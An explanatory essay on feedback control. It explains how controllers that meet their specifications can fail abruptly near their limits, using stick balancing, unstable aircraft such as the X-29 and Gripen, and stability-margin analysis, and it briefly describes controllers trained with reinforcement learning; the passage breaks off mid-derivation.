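# Learned controllers at their specification limits, and what safety margins do

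## Feedback control, specifications and the limits of operation

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system by repeatedly measuring what the system does and correcting it. Thermostats are controllers, as is the software that holds a fighter aircraft level. Engineers build controllers to a specification, a written list of the conditions in which the controller has to work and how well it has to perform in them. A controller can meet its specification in full and still fail badly when conditions go slightly beyond those listed. Engineers usually protect against this with margin, which is capacity held in reserve beyond what the specification requires. Control engineers have long studied both these failures and the use of margin. More recently, they have begun to train controllers by trial and error, or fit them to data, instead of deriving them from equations, and training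 itself affects how much margin remains.

### A stick on a fingertip

Balancing a stick upright on a fingertip involves every part of a control problem. The plant, or physical system under control, is the stick and the hand carrying it. The eyes measure the stick's position, and the brain, which is the controller, uses that measurement to decide how to move the hand. Moving the hand changes the stick's position, which the eyes measure again, so the plant and controller form a closed loop. Leong and Doyle (2016) describe the problem this way for readers outside engineering in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*. They include noise (small random errors in seeing and moving) and delay, both of which are present in every real loop. They take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between seeing and acting.

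The textbook *Control Theory, Second Edition* defines a stable system as one that tends to return to its equilibrium after a disturbance. An unstable system moves further and further away. An upright stick is unstable on its own, but the closed loop of the stick and a person balancing it can be stable, depending on both the stick and the person.

A short stick is harder to balance than a long one because its lean grows faster while the person's delay stays the same. Near the vertical, a small lean grows in proportion to $e^{pt}$, where $t$ is time and, if all the mass sits at the tip, $p=\sqrt{g/L}$ ($g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $L$ the length). The lean of a one-metre stick therefore doubles about every 0.22 seconds, and that of a 25-centimetre stick every 0.11 seconds. Leong and Doyle prove that, whatever the controller, the loop multiplies measurement noise at its worst frequency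 by at least $e^{p\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this bound is about 2.6 for the one-metre stick and more than 6 for the short one. Bad measurement raises the bound further. If the person can see only the middle of the one-metre stick and not the tip, it rises to about 15.

The same arithmetic applies to real machines. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, applied it to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, in a lecture to other control engineers published as *Respect the Unstable*. Stein (2003) calculated that flying the X-29 by hand at its most unstable would be like balancing a one-foot stick, which a pilot could not do for very long.

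### What a specification covers

A specification for a stick-balancing robot might list operating conditions, such as sticks between 0.9 and 1.1 metres long, a delay of up to a quarter of a second and no wind. It would also give performance figures, such as the tip staying within ten centimetres of its starting point for one minute. Both are based on a nominal model, a set of equations that the designer uses in place of the real plant. Such models are usually linear, meaning that doubling the push doubles the effect. IEEE's *Linear feedback control systems* describes the linear model as accurate only over an operating range, since every physical system is nonlinear to some degree.

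Engineers know that the nominal model is inexact, so they specify how large its error may be. MIT's lecture notes *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) represent the real plant as $H=(1+\delta)H_0$, where $H_0$ is the nominal model and $\delta$ is a relative error that may take any value in a stated set. The designer then proves that the loop stays stable for every $\delta$ in the set. Schuster's lecture slides *Multivariable Robust Control* (2023) present the same idea as a procedure in which the designer describes the set of possible plants, then checks first stability and then performance for every plant in it.

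A proof of this kind shows that the loop works for every plant in the set, and it implies nothing about plants outside the set. For example, *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) analyses a controller that pushes in proportion to the stick's lean and to the speed of the lean, both as they were $\tau$ seconds ago. The shortest stick that such a controller can stabilise has length $\tfrac{3}{4}g\tau^2$. In the paper's worked example this is 0.707 metres, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.31 seconds, and at that length the strength of the push has to be exactly right. If the part of the push that responds to the lean may be off by 10%, the shortest workable stick is 1.665 metres, and if it may be off by 50%, the shortest is 6.432 metres.

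Now suppose the specification requires the loop to tolerate an error of 10%. A stick of 1.7 metres passes, and so does a pole of 6.5 metres. At an error of 20% the stick falls and the pole stays up. The two have identical test records, and an engineer who looked only at the pass marks would have no reason to prefer one over the other. (Why the fall can come with little warning is the next section's subject.)

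A machine can also fail its specification and still work. The American military standard for flight controls required a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels. Phase margin is the extra lag that a loop can take before it becomes unstable, and gain margin is the corresponding change in amplification, here a factor of two. Stein showed that no controller could meet the standard with the X-29's airframe and computers, and the best version of his model loop had a phase margin of 35 degrees. The aircraft got a special exemption and flew successfully for several years. The specification limit is the most demanding condition in which the document requires the controller to work. People choose that limit, and the point at which the aircraft actually becomes uncontrollable may be near it or far from it.

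### Four kinds of limit

The operating envelope of a closed loop is the set of states and conditions in which it is meant to operate. Several different things can go wrong at or beyond the edge of the envelope, and it matters which happens first.

One limit is the stability of the loop. With a delay of 0.23 seconds, the formula of Kovacs and colleagues gives a shortest stick of 39 centimetres, but people can balance shorter ones. Insperger and Milton (2017) report that expert balancers with this delay kept a 30-centimetre stick up for 240 seconds, and Morasso, Nomura and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum*, put the limit for well-trained people at 32 centimetres. Insperger and Milton take the experts' success as evidence that the brain predicts where the stick is going rather than only reacting to where it was. If they are right, the 39-centimetre limit applies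 to one simple type of controller, and a better design can lower it. No design can lower it indefinitely, because the noise bound of Leong and Doyle keeps rising as the stick gets shorter.

An actuator, the part that pushes the plant, is in saturation when it reaches its maximum output or speed and cannot respond further. In the pendulum model of Kovacs and colleagues, a stick at rest at an angle $\varphi$ from the vertical swings back only if the fingertip accelerates at more than $g\tan\varphi$. If the hand can accelerate at no more than 3 metres per second squared, a stationary stick leaning more than 17 degrees cannot be brought back, whatever its length, and a stick that is already falling must be caught at a smaller angle. The recoverable set consists of the states from which some permitted action can still bring the plant back. Stein points out that this set always has a boundary when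 an unstable plant has bounded actuators, because the tendency to fall grows with the lean and the available push does not. Better software can make use of the whole set, but enlarging it requires a stronger or faster actuator, or a different plant.

A control loop can be stable, with actuator force to spare, and still violate a constraint on the state. The person balancing the stick may keep it perfectly balanced while walking into a wall, and a motor can hold its speed while its windings overheat. The designer has to specify limits on distance and temperature explicitly, because stability analysis will not reveal them.

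Only a learned controller has an edge of the training data. Such a controller is a rule from measurements to actions whose parameters came from data or from trial and error. Suppose a neural network learned to balance sticks between 0.8 and 1.2 metres long. Nothing physical changes at 0.8 metres, and the network will still produce an action for a stick of 0.6 metres, but that action was never tested in training and may be sensible or useless. The edge is also hard to locate, because a situation can lie outside the data even when each of its measurements looks ordinary on its own. For example, the data may include short sticks and fast falls but no short stick falling fast.

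### Margin, performance and redundancy

Margin is the difference between what a system can tolerate and what its environment or specification requires, measured in the same unit. For a one-metre stick, rearranging the formula of Kovacs and colleagues gives a longest tolerable delay of 0.37 seconds, so a person with a delay of 0.23 seconds has a margin of at most 0.14 seconds. For a half-metre stick, the tolerable delay is 0.26 seconds and the margin is at most 0.03 seconds. The person can balance both sticks at their usual delay, but under this controller an extra 50 milliseconds would make the shorter one fall. In a similar experiment, Kovacs and colleagues had 27 people balance simulated sticks on a computer screen and raised the delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. The length of the shortest stick that people could balance grew with the square of the delay, as the theory predicts.

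Because margin is what remains after subtracting the demand, it can shrink as demand grows, even if the controller doesn't change. Each margin also concerns only one quantity, so a system can have plenty of room in delay but very little in the strength of the push.

Performance is how well the loop works under the conditions it meets, for instance how little the tip of the stick wanders. Good performance is often a sign of poor margin. According to *Control Theory, Second Edition*, most closed loops become unstable as designers turn up the gains to improve performance.

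According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours, which is far too often for an aircraft that cannot fly without its controller. Designers therefore duplicate the hardware in several channels and use a majority vote. Surviving $f$ failures takes $2f+1$ channels, so three channels cover one failure. But if the control law itself is wrong, three working computers running it will issue the same wrong command, and the vote will pass it. Stein calls such shared design errors generic faults. The X-29 carried three analogue backup channels with simpler control laws partly for this reason. Even dissimilar channels do not help when an actuator is already saturated. Redundancy protects only against faults in the controller, so a system also needs margin to protect against conditions harsher than expected.

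### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Reinforcement learning is the main method for obtaining a controller by trial and error. It produces a policy, the field's term for the rule that turns measurements into actions. The policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, written $\theta$. These numbers start close to random, so the stick falls at once.

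The designer supplies a reward, a rule that gives each moment of a trial a score, such as one point for every twentieth of a second that the stick stays up. The training program runs the policy, records the measurements, actions and scores, and adds up the scores. Then it changes $\theta$ slightly so that actions which led to better totals than usual become more likely, and actions which led to worse totals less likely. In symbols, the program seeks a high value of

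$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the number $\gamma$ is slightly below one and makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many trials. One common family of methods does this by repeating the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\nabla J(\theta)$: it estimates from the trials which small change in the numbers would raise $J$ fastest, and takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction. A policy may need millions of such trials.

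None of this works without exploration, which means taking actions partly to gain information. The scores give information only about actions the policy has tried. If it always responds to a lean of two degrees with the same hard push, the records don't show how a gentler push would have done. Training programs therefore add random variation to the actions, usually a lot at first and less later. Engineers who estimate a plant's unknown parameters from measurements have a similar requirement, which they call excitation. The signals must vary enough to reveal the parameters, so engineers can't estimate a stick's length from data recorded while it stands perfectly still.

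When a policy is trained in simulation, a fall does no damage, and a computer can run thousands of sticks at once. But the simulator is a nominal model too, and the policy may depend on details of the simulated stick that the real one lacks. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the program varies the simulated plant (length, friction, delay) from trial to trial. Training on the machine itself removes the modelling error, but it is slow, and the falls and random pushes can damage the machine.

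After training of either kind, engineers usually freeze $\theta$ so that the controller they test is the one that later runs. If the controller keeps learning in service, $\theta$ keeps changing after the acceptance test, and a year later the test results no longer describe the controller in the machine. Adaptive controllers, which retune their own gains while they operate, had the same problem decades before reinforcement learning.

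## Why a controller that meets its specification can fail abruptly

A loop with an unstable plant and a limited actuator may work perfectly well just short of the edge of its recoverable set. One equation is enough to show this:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x+u+d,\qquad |u|\le 1.$$

Here $x$ is the plant's deviation from its target, such as the lean of a stick, $u$ is the controller's push, and $d$ is a disturbance, such as a steady wind. Without a push or a disturbance, the deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time (about a third of a second for a one-metre stick). The controller's push opposes the deviation and is three times as large, $u=-3x$, until it reaches its maximum of 1 at a deviation of one third.

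### The edge of recovery

Take the case without wind first. Inside one third, the equation becomes $dx/dt=-2x$ and any deviation dies out quickly. Beyond one third the actuator is saturated, so $dx/dt=x-1$. A plant that starts at $x_0$ then follows $x(t)=1-(1-x_0)e^{t}$, and if $x_0$ is below 1 it leaves saturation after a time

$$T=\ln\frac{2/3}{1-x_0}.$$

This takes 1.9 units of time from 0.9 and 4.2 from 0.99. At exactly 1, the full push cancels the plant's tendency to fall. From 1.01, the deviation grows slowly at first and passes 2 after 4.6 units. The same holds for negative deviations, with the signs reversed. The recoverable set is therefore every state with $|x|$ below 1, and this simple controller already recovers from all of them.

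Adding a constant disturbance of 0.1, a tenth of the actuator's strength, moves the upper edge of the recoverable set from 1 to 0.9 and the lower edge from −1 to −1.1.

| Starting deviation | Time to leave saturation, $d=0$ | Time to leave saturation, $d=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | never |
| 0.95 | 2.6 | never |
| 0.99 | 4.2 | never |
| 1.01 | never | never |

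Suppose the specification requires recovery from deviations up to 0.95, and the engineers test this on a calm day. The loop recovers in 2.6 units and passes. In a light wind, the same deviation grows until the plant is lost, although that wind has almost no effect on recovery from a deviation of 0.5.

### How feedback hides the approach

A loop can also drift towards the edge while its output looks normal. With a steady disturbance $d$, the unsaturated loop settles at $x=d/2$, with a push of $-3d/2$. If the disturbance rises slowly to 0.6, the deviation reaches 0.3, which may be well within the specification, but the push is at 90% of its maximum and the edge has moved in to 0.4. A bump of slightly more than 0.1 is now enough to lose control of the plant, whereas the undisturbed loop could recover from a bump of 0.99. When $d$ reaches two thirds, the resting point and the edge meet. Above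 that there is no resting point, and the deviation grows without limit.

Monitoring $x$ alone would not predict the failure, because $x$ rises linearly, by half a unit per unit of disturbance $d$, until it diverges. The recovery time from small bumps would not predict it either. While the actuator is unsaturated, $dx/dt=-2(x-d/2)$, so small bumps die out at the same rate whatever the disturbance.

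Tighter control makes approaching saturation harder to detect from the deviation. With $u=-11x$ the loop can withstand a steady disturbance of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the gentler controller, but the deviation at the moment of saturation is only 0.09, compared with 0.33. Many industrial controllers also have integral action, which keeps increasing the push as long as any error remains. In such a loop the steady deviation is zero until the actuator reaches its limit. The sign of trouble is in $u$, so the operator has to monitor the remaining control action as well as the plant's behavior.

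Stein presents the 1986 Chernobyl accident as an example of this kind of failure. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. The rules therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident, the plant held steady at 200 megawatts because the control system and the operators had pulled out nearly all the control rods to compensate for excess cooling water. Six to eight rods remained in the core, where the regulations required at least 30. When the steam returned, the control system drove in its three available banks of rods at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. Stein estimates from the power trace that the reactor was diverging about as fast as a ten-foot broomstick falls. He calls his account very simplified, and it relies on a seminar given in the year of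 the accident. Still, the steady power reading was not evidence that the plant had control action to spare.

### The Gripen accidents

An actuator that reaches its speed limit harms a feedback loop differently from one that reaches the limit of its travel. A control surface that swings through an angle $A$ on either side of centre, at a frequency $\omega$, has to move at speeds up to $A\omega$. If its top speed is 50 degrees per second, it can follow a 5-degree swing at up to 10 radians per second, but a 10-degree swing at only up to 5 radians per second. When the command requires a higher speed, the surface travels at full speed in one direction, turns round late, and travels at full speed in the other. For a sinusoidal command, the phase lag is 38 degrees when the command requires twice the available speed, and 45 degrees when it requires 2.2 times.

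That figure matters because the flight control system of a modern unstable fighter typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees, according to *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996). A large and fast enough command can use up the whole margin, though the margin would appear intact in a test with small commands. The surface also moves less than commanded, which is dangerous because an unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of correction to stay in the air.

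Stein simulated his model of the X-29 with larger and larger step commands. The responses to small commands all had the same shape. As the commands grew, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft diverged after very little further increase.

Saab's JAS 39 Gripen was also unstable without its controller, though by Stein's estimate it diverged only about half as fast as the X-29. Saab lost two Gripens, the first in a landing crash in February 1989, on one of its earliest test flights. Saab's engineers Elgcrona and Kullberg gave the company's account in AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995). Turbulence started the aircraft rolling, and the control system made it very sensitive in roll. Once the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, an oscillation built up, first in roll and then in pitch. This was a pilot-induced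 oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections take effect so late that they strengthen the oscillation instead of stopping it. Saab had known before the flight that the design was sensitive.

After the crash Saab reduced the gains, which also made the aircraft less agile at low speed. For each version of the control system, its engineers typically examined about 1,000 landings for signs that the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed. They used these to derive a criterion for how close the aircraft was to what they called the cliff edge. They later changed the control laws again to regain some of the agility, and found that full stick in roll and pitch together could now saturate the surfaces and make the aircraft depart from controlled flight. Saab decided to keep flying because only a few aircraft were involved, all under close control. It had defined a remedy for the production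 aircraft some months before the second accident.

That accident happened on 8 August 1993, during a display over central Stockholm. SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the report of Sweden's accident investigation board, reconstructs it from the flight recorder. The pilot was in a slow left turn with the wing at an average of 21.7 degrees to the airflow, slightly above the display programme's limit of 20 degrees. Above 20 degrees the automatic roll trim switched off. Because of this and an uneven load, he had to hold the stick about two degrees right of centre. He then rolled out of the turn with a stick movement about as large as in practice flights. Because the movement started off-centre, the stick briefly reached its stop, and the aircraft rolled with about 25% more acceleration than in those flights. When it overshot, he corrected to the left and forward, and the control surfaces reached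 their maximum speed.

From there the aircraft responded later and later to the stick. According to Saab's account, the effective delay in pitch rose from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800. When the pilot pulled back to level the aircraft, the stabilising system was by then also commanding the nose up, and it rose faster than the control surfaces could counter. The pilot lost control about 2.5 seconds after the roll-out began. He had also been flying in 1989, and he ejected unhurt.

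The flight exceeded a written limit, and this contributed to the accident because the trim switched off. But the 20-degree limit was temporary, and SHK judged it to be well below the aircraft's real performance limit. The aircraft ran into a different limit, the maximum speed of its control surfaces, for which the pilot had no continuous indication. A warning light showed when the surfaces reached that speed, but the software delayed every warning by about a second to reduce false alarms, and the light came on when he no longer had the control authority to respond. A few months earlier, pilots evaluating the aircraft had seen the same light during vigorous manoeuvres. They noticed no loss of handling, found the light distracting, and recommended lowering the warning level or removing it.

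SHK described the Gripen's flying qualities as in principle binary, meaning that the aircraft behaves normally until it becomes uncontrollable without warning. In Saab's simulations, pilots had to compensate very extensively just to keep control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time moving at maximum speed, which suggests that the transition was narrow.

SHK attributes both crashes to a deficient control system. Saab explains that the same control surfaces both stabilise the aircraft and carry out the pilot's commands, so a pilot who uses all of their capacity leaves none for stabilisation. A speaker at the workshop noted that every catastrophic pilot-induced oscillation on record had involved surfaces moving at their maximum speed. However, the evaluation pilots' experience shows that reaching this limit doesn't usually lead to disaster.

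Saab's remedy was in software and left the hydraulics unchanged. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson describe a software limiter, placed ahead of the hydraulic actuators, that uses feedback to compensate for its own phase lag, so that the surfaces reverse promptly when the command does. They report a drastic improvement in stability margins. FlightGlobal reported that Saab had completed initial flight trials of software with eleven such filters. According to AGARD's record of Saab's presentation, the change weakened the response to a sudden stick movement and so reduced agility somewhat. Stein also expected redesign to bring limited gains, because a trade-off called Bode's integral (explained in the next section) means that an unstable plant is controlled less well when the control is slower.

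### Gradual and sudden loss of stability

Some loops lose stability without anything so violent. The difference lies in what happens to a swing once it has begun to grow. Let $r$ be the size of an oscillation and $\lambda$ the rate at which small oscillations die out, so that the loop loses stability when $\lambda$ falls to zero. In the simplest gradual case

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\lambda r-r^3.$$

The last term damps large swings more strongly than small ones. When $\lambda$ drops to −0.01, the oscillation grows to a size of 0.1 and stays there, and at −0.04 it reaches 0.2. If $\lambda$ becomes positive again, the oscillation fades. Mathematicians call this a supercritical Hopf bifurcation.

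In the sudden case, the subcritical one, the middle term has the opposite sign and feeds the swing. Something else has to stop it at a larger size. In the form that *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (2026) analyses, the size follows

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\lambda r+r^3-r^5.$$

At $\lambda=-0.01$ the oscillation grows to a size of 1.0, ten times as large as in the gradual case for the same small step past the limit. Raising $\lambda$ back above zero doesn't stop it, because between 0 and 0.25 the state of rest and the large oscillation are both stable, and which one the system ends up in depends on where it starts. To stop the oscillation by changing $\lambda$ alone, an operator has to raise it above 0.25.

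The system is also at risk before it reaches the limit. While both states are stable, a disturbance larger than a certain threshold sends the system into the large oscillation. This threshold falls from 0.53 at $\lambda=0.2$ to 0.34 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.10 at $\lambda=0.01$, yet a stability calculation based on a linear model classifies the system as stable in all three cases. *Symmetry-breaking singular controller design for Bogdanov-Takens bifurcations* (2023) points out that, in control engineering generally, the region in which such a linear result holds can be very small.

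The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Bautin called the two kinds of stability boundary "safe" and "dangerous". After crossing a safe boundary, as *The Impact of Damping in Second-Order Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains for power grids, a system stays close to its old state and the operator has time to bring it back, whereas after crossing a dangerous one it moves far from that state. The one-equation plant at the start of this section has a simpler dangerous boundary, with no large oscillation to limit the runaway. Control surfaces moving at their maximum speed also tend to make a loop's boundary dangerous, because larger swings bring more lag and less effective correction.

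One aircraft can have both kinds of boundary. Kolb (2017), in *Bifucation analysis of the flight dynamics of a fighter aircraft*, studied a computer model of an F-18 research aircraft. As the elevator moves further, the model loses stability and begins to oscillate slowly, exchanging height and speed. The oscillation appears gradually at 50% throttle and suddenly at 60%, with the change at about 53%. An engineer who tested only at 50% would correctly conclude that the boundary was safe at that setting, but would miss the sudden onset at 60%. The model's turning rate also jumped when the rudder moved from 19 to 21 degrees, and Kolb concludes that the rudder's usable range ends before its mechanical stop. The model was held at sea level and had no pilot or flight controller, so these results describe only the bare airframe.

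The size of disturbance that a loop can survive does not always shrink as the loop approaches its stability boundary, so engineers cannot rely on it to infer how close the boundary is. *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) presents several systems, including a power-system model with delayed control, that tolerate the widest range of disturbances close to the point where they lose stability altogether.

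### Two definitions: brittleness and cliffs

Two papers propose ways to quantify the difference between gradual and abrupt failure. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) borrows its terms from materials science, where a brittle material such as glass breaks with little deformation and a ductile one such as copper stretches first. It defines stress as the amount by which a condition exceeds its specified tolerance, hardness as performance within tolerance, and ductility as performance beyond it. Brittleness is the ratio of hardness to ductility, both measured as areas under a curve of performance against conditions.

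Their definition lets a designer weigh performance outside the specification against performance inside it. They weight hardness and ductility by how often the system is inside or outside its tolerance and by what performance in each case is worth to the user. Suppose a brittle design has a hardness of 10 and a ductility of 1, and another design has 8 and 4. If performance is worth the same inside and outside, the brittle design is better when conditions stay within tolerance more than 60% of the time. If performance outside is worth ten times as much because failure there is so serious, that threshold rises to about 94%. Ordinary testing against a specification measures hardness but not ductility.

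The brittleness ratio depends heavily on where the specification sets its limit. If the one-equation plant scores 1 wherever it recovers and 0 elsewhere, its brittleness for positive deviations without wind is 1 with a written limit of 0.5 and 19 with a written limit of 0.95. The ratio is therefore useful for measuring how much margin the specification leaves, but it doesn't show whether performance beyond the limit declines gradually or abruptly. Ductility is measured as an area, so it is the same whether performance falls steadily to zero over one unit beyond the limit or stays perfect for half a unit and then drops to zero.

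The physicist Jonathan Katz measures the slope directly. Katz (2018), in *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space*, defines a cliff as a region where some measure of performance $Y$ changes steeply with the parameters, that is, where

$$\left|\frac{\partial Y}{\partial \ln x_i}\right|$$

is large. The $x_i$ are uncertain quantities, such as a reaction rate or the strength of a metal, and the logarithm makes the result independent of their units. No written tolerance enters into it.

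Katz worked through two simple models. In the first, a spark heats a small region of flammable gas. As the starting temperature rises past a threshold, the amount of gas that burns jumps from almost none to almost all, and it changes little on either side of that threshold. The second model is a copper rod under tension. Each equal addition to the load stretches the rod more than the last, until it breaks at a strain of about 26%. Unlike the gas model, the rod has no second flat region beyond the point of failure.

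In both models, sensitivity to every parameter peaked in the same place. Katz suggests that this probably also holds for uncertainties the designer doesn't know about, and the one-equation plant is consistent with that. Near the edge, its recovery time $T$ rises steeply with the starting deviation $x_0$. The slope is $1/(1-x_0)$, which is 10 at $x_0 = 0.9$, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The sensitivity of $T$ to a small disturbance is almost the same, $1/(1-x_0)-1.5$. The engineers who tested to 0.95 didn't test in wind. But if they had plotted recovery times instead of only recording a pass, they would have seen the curve steepen and known that a limit was close.

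Two models and a worked example are weak support for a general rule, and Katz himself names an exception. A brittle material stretches in proportion to the load until it snaps, so its curve doesn't steepen before the break. The steady error of the feedback loop likewise grows in proportion to a slowly rising disturbance until the loop fails, as the straight line $x=d/2$ showed. Whether engineers see a steep slope before failure therefore depends on which quantity they plot. For this loop, the time to recover from a large kick gives warning, but the steady error does not.

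Katz also observes that optimisation tends to move designs towards cliffs, because saving mass, cost or material usually means giving up margin. (A later section deals with optima that lie exactly on a constraint.)

### When failure is gradual

Change one sign in the first equation, so that the plant returns to rest by itself, and keep the same actuator and controller:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+u+d.$$

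The steady deviation is now $d/4$ until the actuator saturates at a disturbance of 1.33, and $d-1$ beyond that. It is 0.5 at a disturbance of 1.5 and 1 at a disturbance of 2. After saturation, the deviation grows four times as fast with the disturbance as before, but it does not keep growing if the disturbance is constant, and it shrinks when the disturbance does. Saturation alone therefore does not make a failure abrupt. Similarly, on an unusually cold day, a house with its boiler at full power is a few degrees too cool, and it warms up when the weather changes.

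Even the unstable plant can survive a large disturbance if it is short. A steady disturbance of 1 is 1.5 times the largest that the controller can withstand indefinitely. But if it begins when the plant is at rest, the deviation takes about 1.65 units of time to reach 1, and if the disturbance stops before then, the plant recovers completely. A specification that gives only a maximum disturbance omits duration, which also matters.

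Ductile metals also tolerate a small overload. A part stressed slightly beyond its elastic limit stretches and hardens, with permanent damage but no break, and Katz describes the outcome as predictable. Bush and colleagues have a separate term for degradation that a system can't reverse. Such degradation need not be sudden, since a part can bend slowly and never straighten.

A gradual decline also helps the person or program supervising a loop only if they receive some signal of it in time. SHK notes that the pilot of a conventional aircraft can normally sense the edge of the envelope approaching as well as read it from instruments, so a skilled pilot can fly right up to it without losing control. The Gripen gave only weak cues of this kind through sound, vibration and stick force. Its designers were still developing a limiter to keep the pilot from crossing the edge, and SHK observes that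 such a limiter always reduces performance.

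## Stability margins, what they guarantee and what they cost

Engineers can calculate how close a loop is to instability without running the machine near that point. They work out how a signal changes on one trip round the loop, and how much more it would have to change before the loop sustained an oscillation by itself.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose an engineer cuts the loop open, feeds in a small sine wave of frequency $\omega$ and records the signal that returns after passing through the controller and the plant. If the loop is linear, the returning signal is a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and usually delayed. The complex number $L(j\omega)$, where $j$ is the square root of −1, describes both changes. Its magnitude is the amplification and its angle is the phase shift. The function $L$, the plant multiplied by the controller, is called the loop transfer function.

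The controller subtracts each measurement from its target, so the returning signal normally opposes the deviation that caused it. But if $L(j\omega)=-1$, a sine wave at frequency $\omega$ comes back inverted and the same size. The subtraction inverts it again, so the oscillation sustains itself once the loop is closed. Engineers therefore call −1 the critical point. They plot $L(j\omega)$ for all frequencies as a curve in the complex plane and check how close the curve comes to −1.

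On this plot, the gain margin is the factor that brings the curve to −1 through amplification alone, and the phase margin is the angle that does so through phase alone. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, work out both for the loop

$$L(s)=\frac{25}{s^3+10s^2+10s+10},\qquad s=j\omega.$$

At 3.16 radians per second (about half a cycle per second), $L$ equals −0.278. Multiplying the gain by 3.6 moves that point to −1, so the upper gain margin is 3.6, or 11 decibels (a factor $g$ is $20\log_{10}g$ decibels). The gain has no lower limit because this plant is stable without a controller. At 1.78 radians per second, $L$ has a magnitude of one and its phase is 29.1 degrees short of −180 degrees, so the phase margin is 29.1 degrees. An extra delay of about 0.29 seconds would reduce it to zero.

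### When gain and phase change together

A real plant usually differs from its model in both gain and phase at once. MIT's lecture notes show that a gain margin covers only the relative errors $\delta$ (defined in the first section) that lie along a straight line in the complex plane, and a phase margin only those along an arc, which leaves most possible errors covered by neither.

The disk margin covers an area instead. In its most common form, the engineer multiplies $L$ by

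$$f=\frac{2+\delta}{2-\delta},\qquad |\delta|<\alpha,$$

where $\delta$ is any complex number smaller than $\alpha$, and looks for the largest $\alpha$ at which the loop is stable for every such $f$. Seiler and colleagues find 0.46 for their small loop. The corresponding disk contains pure gain changes from 0.63 to 1.59 and pure phase shifts of up to 25.8 degrees, along with all the mixtures inside it. They also calculate a change on the edge of the disk that makes the loop unstable, and it amounts to 23% more gain together with 23 degrees more lag. Gain alone would have had to rise by 260%.

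The small phase margin in that loop would already have worried a careful engineer. Seiler and colleagues give another loop whose curve passes close to −1 even though it has a phase margin of 45 degrees and is stable for any gain between 0.2 and 2.1 times its design value. The phase margin doesn't reflect how close the curve comes because it depends only on frequencies where $L$ has a magnitude of exactly one, and near −1 this curve reaches a magnitude of only 0.993. By their formula, raising the gain by 1% cuts the phase margin from 45 degrees to about 15. Raising the gain by 10% and adding 5 degrees of lag brings the loop to the point of instability.

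Designers working by hand with graphs rarely produced a loop with good classical margins but little tolerance of combined changes, because their controllers were too simple. Seiler and colleagues warn that a computer searching over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while reducing that tolerance. Neural networks are a very rich class, so the warning probably applies even more strongly to learned controllers. A similar problem arises in machines with several actuators or sensors. Engineers often test one channel at a time with the others held at their nominal values, which can overstate how well the machine tolerates small errors in several channels at once.

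### Sensitivity

The distance to the critical point also determines how well the loop works before it fails. The sensitivity function

$$S=\frac{1}{1+L}$$

is the deviation with feedback divided by the deviation without it, at each frequency. Where $|S|$ is 0.2, feedback removes four fifths of the effect of a disturbance, and where it is 3 the feedback triples it. Since $|1+L|$ is the distance from −1 to the curve, the largest value of $|S|$ is one divided by the shortest distance. If $M$ stands for that peak, then halving the distance doubles $M$.

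The small loop illustrates this when the designer raises the controller's gain from 10 to 75 (the example above used 25).

| Controller gain | Share of a steady disturbance that remains | Largest amplification $M$ | Upper gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 | 9.0 | 77° |
| 25 | 29% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 29° |
| 50 | 17% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 11° |
| 75 | 12% | 18 | 1.2 | 3° |

Steady disturbances have less effect as the gain rises, so the loop in the last row would do best in a test with a constant load. But that loop multiplies a disturbance at about 2.9 radians per second by 18, and a 20% error in the plant's gain would make it unstable.

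A low peak guarantees both classical margins. If the peak is $M$, the upper gain margin is at least $M/(M-1)$ and the phase margin is at least $2\arcsin(1/2M)$. A peak of 2 guarantees a factor of two in gain but only 29 degrees of phase, and guaranteeing 45 degrees takes a peak of 1.31 or less. Good classical margins don't limit the peak, as Grauer notes in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA analysis. The loop with 45 degrees of phase margin has a peak of about 8. Grauer reports that typical recommendations in other aerospace work keep the curve between 0.5 and 0.75 away from −1.

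### The guarantee for LQR

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) has good stability margins automatically. It controls a linear plant whose full state it can measure, and it minimises a quadratic cost, which is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort over time. In 1977 Michael Safonov and Michael Athans proved that the loop stays stable for any gain from half its design value upwards, with no upper limit, or for any phase shift of up to 60 degrees. With several actuators, the result holds for changes in all of them at once, provided that the cost penalises each actuator's effort separately.

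For a single actuator, the reason is geometric. Optimality implies that

$$|1+L(j\omega)|\ge 1$$

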